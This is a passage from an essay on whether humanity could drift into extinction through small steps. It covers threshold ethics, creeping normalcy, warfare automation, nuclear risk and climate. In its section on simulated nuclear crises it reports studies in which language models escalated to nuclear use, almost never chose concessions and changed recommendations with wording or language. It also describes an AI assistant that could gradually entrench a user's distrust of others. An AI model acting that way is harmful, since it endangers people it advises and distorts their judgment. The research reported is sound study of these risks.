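Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that a series of steps cannot do harm if no step changes how anyone feels. Suppose a torture device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. He answers no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still answer no at 1,000, so at least one step must feel different. The difference may be very small. Perhaps he reports mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10.

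Kagan concludes that all these cases involve thresholds. His main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher orders another crate of 25 only when he has sold 25, so a single purchase will probably change nothing. But it has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference, and if it does, it affects 25 birds:

Expected harm = 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

On average, then, the shopper does as much harm as if the butcher ordered a new bird for every sale, because the large harm makes up for the small chance of causing it. Likewise, if one of a million similar steps will kill all eight billion people, and nobody can tell which, each step kills 8,000 people on average. A step that is almost certainly harmless can therefore be a very bad bet. Parfit similarly argues that nuclear engineers cannot ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance of disaster from each component when there are many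 reactors with many components. A small yearly risk becomes serious over centuries for the same reason.

Other philosophers accept only part of Kagan's argument. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that every such case has a threshold but argues that people might cross it without perceiving it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, the step that crosses the threshold might still do no harm that counts. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* describes cases with no sharp cutoff, where there may be no fact about whether one more contribution played any part. It still gives a reason to hold back, since a step can make a harm more secure without determining whether it happens.

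These doubts matter less for extinction than for pain, because it is almost always clear whether anyone is alive, while it can be unclear whether a pain has got worse. If a series of steps ends in extinction, there was a last point at which stopping would have left survivors. Luck may have partly determined where that point fell, and people may have had no way to identify it.

A more practical objection is that one person may achieve almost nothing by stopping. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes Kagan's and Parfit's reasoning about expected harm, and Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports how Budolfson applies his doubts to the climate. Even if one car trip pushes emissions over a threshold, billions of other people's emissions would have crossed it a tiny fraction of a second later without that trip. Nefsky finds one exception,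 in which global emissions peak exactly at a threshold, but this is very unlikely.

She then raises a dilemma. If the expected harm of a car trip is tiny, Kagan's method permits "Ms. Lavish" to drive her SUV for fun every Sunday. If the expected harm is large enough to forbid those drives, the method also forbids "Ms. Green", who lives very frugally, from occasionally driving to the woods to hike. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a rule for individuals, but for the drift argument it mainly shows that the decision to stop usually has to be collective, because one person who gives up driving delays the threshold only by an instant, while a billion people giving it up might prevent it from ever being reached.

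### When each step benefits the person who takes it

In Parfit's "Commuter's Dilemma", people can travel to work by car or by bus, and extra traffic slows both equally. Someone who drives saves a little time but might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Each delay is too small to complain about, but together they add up to more than half an hour. If driving saves the driver ten minutes, the total loss is over three times the gain. When most people drive to save themselves time, they all have a slower journey every day.

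In Parfit's example of a fishing village, each fisherman catches more if he does not limit his catch, whatever the others do, and each has only a trivial effect on any other fisherman. None of them does anything he believes to be wrong, but after a few seasons the total catch has fallen so far that they cannot feed themselves or their children. This is nearly the whole argument that humanity could drift into extinction, applied to one village.

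Parfit argues that altruists who understood the facts would avoid this disaster. He does not think people who care only about themselves would, because each of them is better off fishing without limit. A limit that binds everyone could help these self-interested fishermen. They would all gain from it, so they have a reason to agree to it, provided that someone can enforce it.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem, which he called the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. People preferred to drive, fly or take the bus in good weather and needed the train mainly in bad weather, so the railway lost money and closed. Travellers had made hundreds of separate choices about how to travel, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway. *A Closed Road* (Futility Closet, 2016) quotes Kahn's general conclusion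 that consumers might well have voted against the result of their own purchases. He blamed the "narrowness of the contexts" in which they chose.

Kahn's problem could be solved fairly simply, at least in principle, by letting people vote on the large decision and pay for what they choose. That would help the self-torturer less, because he can see the whole dial from the beginning and is still tempted every week.

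### What follows from a series of small steps

All of these cases show that a series of steps can be harmful even if each step is harmless. It is a mistake to judge the series by comparing each step only with the one before it. Setting 501 feels the same as setting 500, but both could still feel very different from setting 0. An official who approves a series of AI systems one at a time, as Vredenburgh expects politicians to do, could make the same mistake.

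The fact that small harms can add up to a fatal result does not mean that they will, because small benefits add up in the same way. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which he may not notice, but the thousand pints together relieve his thirst. Logic alone cannot show whether a trend's harms will outweigh its benefits.

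Harm may also stop accumulating. Suppose factories add 1 unit of a poison to a lake every year, and a tenth of the poison already there breaks down each year. The amount rises quickly at first but then levels off just below 10 units, because at 10 units as much would break down each year as the factories add.

| Share that breaks down each year | Lethal level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 units | Lethal in year 12 |
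| One tenth | 12 units | Never lethal |
| One tenth | 8 units | Lethal in year 16 |

The yearly step is the same in all three rows, so the outcome depends on how fast the damage heals and whether it can reach a lethal level. Quinn's dial also leaves open whether damage can become lethal, because it ends in agony rather than death. Premise 3 can therefore be true of a trend that never comes close to killing everyone.

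### Why people overlook gradual harm

In his 2005 book *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond used the term "creeping normalcy" (also called creeping normality) for slow change that people come to accept because they judge each year against the last few. Ordinary ups and downs from year to year hide the trend. In 1998 Diamond returned to a part of Montana he had last seen more than 40 years earlier. Much of the summer snow he remembered on the mountains had gone, but friends who had lived there all along were less aware of the change.

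Diamond's most famous example is Easter Island (Rapa Nui), whose inhabitants lost their palm forest over several centuries. He suggested that nobody was likely to object when someone cut down the last palm, because the remaining trees had long been small and of little economic use. In his account, deforestation then led to hunger, war and a collapse in population before Europeans arrived in 1722.

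Recent genetic work contradicts the last part of this story. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains date from 1670 to 1950. A severe fall in population leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because they all descend from the few survivors. The researchers compared the genomes with simulations of different population histories. They rejected a severe collapse in the 1600s and found that the population had probably kept growing until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and then epidemics devastated it.

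The forest did disappear, though rats that ate palm seeds may have been partly responsible. Easter Island is still a plausible example of people losing something important so gradually that they don't prevent it, but no longer a good example of a society destroying itself that way. The islanders seem to have adapted. Even in Diamond's version, thousands survived, so it was never evidence for premise 5.

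Slow dangers may also get less attention from researchers. Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. According to Cooke's summary, in an introduction to risk research on the Effective Altruism Forum, sexy risks begin suddenly, involve impressive technology and belong to an obvious field, as asteroids belong to astronomy. Unsexy risks build up gradually, result mainly from people's behaviour and attitudes, and cut across many fields, so no existing institution is responsible for them. They are harder to study, explain and fund.

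This reasonably explains why people might neglect a danger, but it does not show that a neglected danger is serious. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which she considers the most neglected global risk. Others worry that people will have too few children. Both trends are gradual and depend on behaviour, so we cannot use her categories to judge which concern is better founded.

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how organizations can drift toward danger even when they employ people to prevent accidents. A company has to avoid going bankrupt, overworking its staff and having a serious accident. Managers look for ways to save money and workers look for ways to save effort, and both tend to use up the safety margin. The company gets constant reminders of its costs and workload, but it may not find out where the safety boundary is until it crosses it. Extra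 protection does not always help, because safety features can encourage managers to work faster and take less care, as Cooke notes.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets after its rubber seals failed. Engineers first saw damage to these seals in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they studied the damage, judged that enough margin remained, and accepted it as normal, so only worse damage would cause alarm the next time. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules but concluded that they had mostly followed them. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made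 the boosters warned that the cold might stop the seals from working, but they could not prove it, and their managers overruled them.

NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years and redesigned the joint, so this harm did lead to a correction. But in 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart after a piece of foam damaged its wing, and NASA had come to accept foam strikes in much the same way. Both cases are persuasive evidence of how drift happens, but they give little evidence of how often it ends in disaster, because investigators study the organizations that had accidents. Plenty of others presumably tolerate small faults for decades without one.

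In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the computer scientists Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu apply a similar idea to everyday AI use. They define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their example is a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and acceptable, but over many conversations the assistant could make it harder for that person to consider any other explanation.

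Li, Jiang and Liu give three reasons why people miss gradual harms. No single event attracts attention. Causes are hard to tell from effects, since someone who becomes lonelier while using an AI assistant may be using it because they are lonely. And researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline.

They also warn that repetition alone does not prove harm, because it can help people learn or give them useful support. Anyone who claims that a pattern is harmful has to name the harm and show that the pattern contributes to it. In one four-week study they discuss, researchers assigned chatbot users different types of conversation, and the type made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so the extra use may have been a symptom of their problems rather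 than the cause.

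## Whether changes in warfare are raising the risk of extinction

Armed forces have handed the use of force to machines in small steps, each of which solved a military problem. Together these steps have made wars faster and harder for people to control, which fits the first three premises of the drift argument fairly well. They support premise 5 much less, because drones kill people a few at a time. The weapons that could kill billions are nuclear, and there are far fewer of them than in the 1980s.

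### From remote pilots to drone swarms

In 2001 the United States began firing missiles from Predators, drones whose pilots sat safely on the ground. A person still chose each target and fired each missile. Russia and Ukraine now fight in a similar way with small, cheap drones that operators steer through video goggles. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million of these in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. *What happens when war gets automated?*, from the donor-advice group Founders Pledge, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a drone at around $1,000. An army without drones has to risk soldiers or expensive aircraft to do the same.

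The main reason for automatic targeting is speed. A missile skimming the sea may leave a ship's crew only seconds to react, so since about 1980 navies have used guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. On land, the slow part was finding targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that Israeli intelligence had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system now produced 100 a day. People still approved the strikes, but approving 100 targets a day leaves little time to check each one. An army that still found targets at the old pace would probably lose its guns and command posts to an opponent with such a system before it had found the opponent's.

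Jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a reason to let drones fly themselves. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which the enemy can break by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre, which can't be jammed but limits how far they can fly. In others, the operator picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone towards it for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A side that refused to use it would need roughly five times as many drones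 to hit the same number of targets.

A person still picks the target in that arrangement. But software that recognizes a tank well enough to follow it is close to being able to search for one. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks on to a soldier's face and then fires.

Drone swarms help armies that are short of trained operators. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarming software more than 100 times, usually with three drones that coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. The software cut the number of people needed for such an attack from nine to three. These swarms are small, but an army without the software will struggle against one that has it.

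The United States is now reorganizing its forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th of the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that direct its operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Congress must still pass legislation to create it, and the target date is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways to connect front-line units with engineers and move spending decisions closer to them. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt".

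Each of the armed services will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army had already started, with a memo of 1 October ordering its vice chief of staff to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Vincent adds that the services are introducing new job specialties for autonomous warfare. These could contribute to lock-in, because officers who build careers on these weapons will have a reason to defend them.

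### Fewer warheads, but more of them ready to use

Nuclear arsenals shrank for most of the period in which drones developed. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). In January 2026 it had about 12,187, more than 80 percent fewer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives the same count in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of its yearbook.

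The total hides a change of direction in the part of the arsenal that governments could actually use.

| Warheads | January 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12,187 | Down 144 |
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,745 | Up about 130 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 | Up about 100 |

According to *World nuclear forces* (2026), the total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and Korda, who wrote the paper, expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. Part of the rise in usable warheads reflects new information about Russia's forces, so one year's figures are weak evidence of a trend. But countries' plans all allow for more warheads. China has about 620 and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, France has ordered an increase,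 and the United Kingdom has raised its ceiling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, has also expired. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It ended in February 2026 without a replacement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to the main limits as long as the United States did. But the treaty also required the two countries to exchange data about their forces, and without that data each will find it harder to tell whether the other is staying within the limits.

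Governments automated parts of their nuclear warning systems long before modern AI. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, though it apparently needed a crew in a bunker to operate it.

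Many nuclear command and communication systems now use AI. Kristensen and Korda write that experts assume it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and monitoring forces, and does not choose targets or advise leaders in a crisis. Secrecy makes this hard to check. The UN General Assembly has adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in these systems.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, made the commitment together in 2024. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the unofficial talks that preceded their statement, notes that the commitment entered US law a few weeks later. These pledges are a real restraint, and they are easy to keep as long as nobody sees much advantage in letting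 a machine order a launch. But they cover only the final decision and do not stop AI from shaping the warnings, intelligence and options that a leader sees in the few minutes before making it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have tested what language models do in such situations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one and told only that player that this had happened.

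At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys a country. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent scaled back only a quarter of the time. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2.

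Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect. Still, a model that looks restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result about nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on crisis escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times by choosing from a fixed list, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, between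 8 and 22 percent of the time depending on the model.

Much of the gap between the two studies probably arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games of that length would include at least one nuclear use, which is still only half of Payne's figure. The rest of the gap may come from the setting, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent that kept escalating.

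The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study also varied from run to run. All five runs produced the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a system for advice might therefore get a different recommendation by asking again. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real strategy, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

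Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect how often it chooses a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game against a country with none. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. When their side was already winning and didn't need to launch, four of the models still launched every time in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of those runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 percent. The game made launching as attractive as possible, so these rates are weak evidence of what models would do in a real crisis, where the enemy could strike back.

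Payne points out that no government proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war, and companies have since released newer models than the ones tested. The results are best read as a warning about using models as advisers, because a model that rarely suggests a concession, or whose recommendation depends on wording, could make a crisis worse even if a human gives every order.

### How many people a nuclear war could kill

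In 1958 a White House adviser, Robert Cutler, wrote to President Eisenhower that after a nuclear war "life on the planet might be extinguished". Nobody at the time could calculate the effects. Scientists have since identified smoke as the main danger. Burning cities would send black smoke into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The smoke could block sunlight for years, and the cold, drought and darkness would ruin harvests around the world.

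*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarizes estimates of the famine that nuclear war could cause. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere would cut global production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. Smaller nuclear wars like this one could threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine. A war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tonnes of smoke, which would cause about 6 billion people to starve.

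The higher figure depends on what people do afterwards. Robock and colleagues assume that international trade stops, which makes the famine worse. They also assume that people waste no food, eat half of their livestock in the first year, and use half of the crops that would have fed the animals. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at the minimum ration and lets the rest starve. Real governments would probably distribute food less efficiently. The estimate also leaves out radioactive fallout and the loss of fertilizer, seeds, transport and public order. But Rivers and colleagues concluded in 2024 that continued trade, food aid and rapid changes in what people grow and eat could prevent many of the famine deaths, perhaps all of them.

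The amount of smoke is just as uncertain. Most estimates of famine rely on a 2022 study that, as Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production* explains, calculated the soot from six possible wars and fed it into a climate model. Other climate models also show soot disrupting the climate. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes similar effects in a British model. But all of these models start with smoke that has already risen. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that the simulation used a suburban area with much less to burn than a dense city. A 2025 report by the US National Academies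 called for better data on this question, and a UN panel is due to publish its own study of nuclear war in 2027.

Damage to the ozone layer from a nuclear war would add relatively few deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates more than 75,000 excess deaths in some cases, while earlier research it cites estimated that between 260 million and 5.3 billion people would be short of food two years after a war.

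Even if the estimate of 6 billion deaths is right, about 2 billion people would survive. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, gives a more severe warning in *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), its announcement of an October 2026 lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. The announcement says deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach "the population of the planet". It compares nuclear winter with the more extreme effects of the asteroid that killed about 75 percent of known species 66 million years ago. This is a reason to take extinction seriously, but the announcement does not describe how the last survivors would die.

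Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study of nuclear winter, told Carl Shulman in 2012 that he would put the chance of zero survivors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for the case with 150 million tonnes of smoke. He expected people in parts of the Southern Hemisphere to survive. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson later found that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were among the islands best placed to feed themselves through a nuclear winter. Oman's estimate is one person's judgment, but it is consistent with RAND's conclusion that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead.

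### What drones add to the danger

Autonomous weapons are even less likely to kill everyone directly. At $1,000 a person, the price for soldiers near a front line, killing eight billion people would cost $8 trillion. That is about three years of the world's military spending at its 2024 level, so money alone would not prevent it. But finding people in remote valleys and on islands would cost far more, and somebody would have to want them all dead. Founders Pledge reports a Metaculus forecast of a 75 percent chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That would be a terrible new form of terrorism, but it is many orders of magnitude short of extinction.

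The greater danger is that cheap drones could start or widen a nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. The drones damaged or destroyed bombers that Russia would use in a nuclear war. Until recently only a major power could have attacked those aircraft. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces to a surprise attack has reason to keep more of them on alert, or to use them early.

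Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A month earlier, India had struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI notes that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. These cases suggest that leaders can still choose not to escalate. But these leaders had hours or days to think, and future leaders will have less time as warfare gets faster.

### Treaties, talks and a refused limit

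The fall in nuclear warheads from 70,000 is the strongest evidence that humanity can correct dangerous trends in warfare. Robock and colleagues believe that the discovery of nuclear winter helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to end the arms race. If so, the two leaders responded partly to a theoretical danger, much as governments did with the ozone layer. The treaties that followed worked because each side could count the other's missiles and bombers.

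That correction has proved reversible. New START has ended, and in May 2026 the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closed without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a cycle in which the great powers protect their own security in ways that make everyone less secure. Reductions that took decades to negotiate can end much faster, and each generation of leaders has to choose restraint again.

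Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a nonbinding General Assembly resolution that called for wider talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Limits on autonomy are also harder to verify than limits on missiles, because a drone that needs an operator can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other.

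Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tried to set a limit. It asked the US government for assurances that it would not use the models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for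 the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

One can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. But whoever is right, the dispute makes self-correction by companies look unlikely, because a firm that refuses can lose its government business and the Pentagon can look for another supplier. Of the four conditions for self-correction, warfare most clearly fails to meet the one that somebody can act without losing too much to rivals.

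### Effect on the yearly risk

Changes in warfare mainly affect the chance of a sudden disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a large nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, and that faster weapons, growing arsenals and the loss of treaties double it to 1 percent. The chance of such a war within a century then rises from 39 to 63 percent. The chance of extinction roughly doubles, but it depends much more on how likely such a war is to kill everyone.

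| Chance that a large nuclear war kills everyone | Extinction risk over a century, at 0.5 percent a year | Extinction risk over a century, at 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Oman's higher figure) | 0.005 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The figures assume that neither chance changes during the century. On Oman's estimate, the risk of extinction from nuclear war would be very small even after the doubling, though such a war could still be the worst event in human history. Changes in warfare would create a large risk of extinction only if Oman was far too optimistic or if something else would kill the survivors.

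Other kinds of drift could make a nuclear war deadlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that food, water, energy and financial systems are so tightly linked that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far beyond the blast zones. This fragility, which Arnscheidt and colleagues describe, could leave fewer and more isolated survivors, but only if a war triggered the failures.

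Changes in warfare are better evidence that the yearly risk of extinction is rising than that humanity is gradually drifting toward it. Armies could keep handing decisions about force to machines for centuries without killing everyone, provided no great war broke out. The exception would be if people gradually lost control of the weapons, but whether that would lead to extinction depends on how many civilian decisions they had also handed to machines.

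## Whether energy use is leading toward extinction

Burning fossil fuels is the clearest real case of small steps adding up to serious harm. Nobody does noticeable damage by driving to work, and the fuels that changed the climate also heated homes and kept hospitals running. Energy use therefore fits the first three premises of the drift argument better than warfare does. Researchers disagree about whether people will stop global warming in time (premise 4), and few have tried to describe how it could kill everyone (premise 5).

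### Why one tonne doesn't matter and the total does

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' climate promises each year with the cuts needed to meet their goals. According to its October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and about 0.1°C to peak warming.

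By that rule, one tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about half a trillionth of a degree. The average person accounts for roughly five tonnes a year, so an 80-year lifetime adds about a fifth of a billionth of a degree, which no thermometer could detect. Eight billion such lifetimes add about 1.6°C. Each tonne still does harm. In 2016 the climate scientists Dirk Notz and Julienne Stroeve estimated that a tonne reduces the Arctic's September sea ice by about 3 square metres.

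The warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Oceans and plants absorb about half of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The atmosphere now holds more carbon dioxide than at any time in at least 2 million years, according to UNEP. Halving emissions would slow the warming, but it would stop only when emissions fell to about zero. Temperatures would then stay roughly level for centuries.

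Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that growth in greenhouse gas emissions slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016. But even if emissions stopped growing, they would still warm the planet by 0.1°C every five years.

The people causing the damage also don't see all of it right away. The oceans take up most of the extra heat and warm slowly, and ice sheets respond over centuries. Sulphur from fossil fuels forms tiny particles that reflect some sunlight, which cancels a few tenths of a degree of warming for as long as people keep burning the fuels. Meanwhile, limiting warming gets harder. If countries had started in 2019, cutting emissions by an average of 5 percent a year could have kept warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. UNEP's best remaining scenario requires cuts of 5.7 percent a year, and warming would still peak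 at 1.7 to 1.8°C. To have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, people would also have to remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years' worth of current emissions.

### How much warming to expect

Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports UNEP's latest projections. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that monitors governments' policies, gives similar ones.

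| What governments do | Warming by 2100, UNEP (October 2026) | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C |
| Do everything they have announced | – | 1.9°C |

The two sets of figures are not independent, because UNEP uses some of the tracker's data. Each figure is also the middle of a wide range, which for the tracker's estimate under current policies is 2.2 to 3.4°C.

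The year 2100 is an arbitrary end point, especially for an argument about change over centuries. Under current policies, temperatures would still be rising then. By UNEP's rule, another hundred years of emissions at today's rate would add about 2°C, bringing total warming to nearly 5°C by 2200.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a different state and keeps changing even if the warming stops. In October 2025, 160 scientists concluded in the *Global Tipping Points Report* that warm-water coral reefs were already passing theirs. In September 2026, UNEP published a report on exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) lists the other systems described in the report as at growing risk: the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest,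 and the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north.

Tipping points are a literal form of lock-in. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a model in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the present ice sheet does not return even if temperatures go back to today's level. Crossing one tipping point can also trigger another.

But irreversible changes can be very slow and need not be lethal. The ice sheets would probably take centuries or millennia to melt. People would lose many of their largest cities but would have time to leave them. The Atlantic currents could fail within decades, which would damage European harvests and shift tropical rains. Either change would still leave habitable land.

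### What a planetary boundary measures

Planetary boundaries are limits that the Earth scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 for nine processes that keep the planet stable. According to the 2026 Planetary Health Check, an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, humanity has crossed seven of the nine. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disrupted nutrient cycles, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. The other three, land use, fresh water and ocean acidification, are in a zone of increasing risk. Energy use is the main cause of only two of the seven, climate change and ocean acidification. The boundaries for the ozone layer and for particles in the air are still intact, and according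 to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), they are the only two to have improved over the past decade.

Scientists define each planetary boundary by one or two measurable quantities. One of the quantities for climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide. The boundary is 350 parts per million, and the high-risk zone starts at 450. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* reports that the 2025 assessment put the level at 423. Researchers place the boundary at the cautious end of an uncertain range, so crossing it means that the risk of large or irreversible change has started to rise, but a tipping point may still be some way off.

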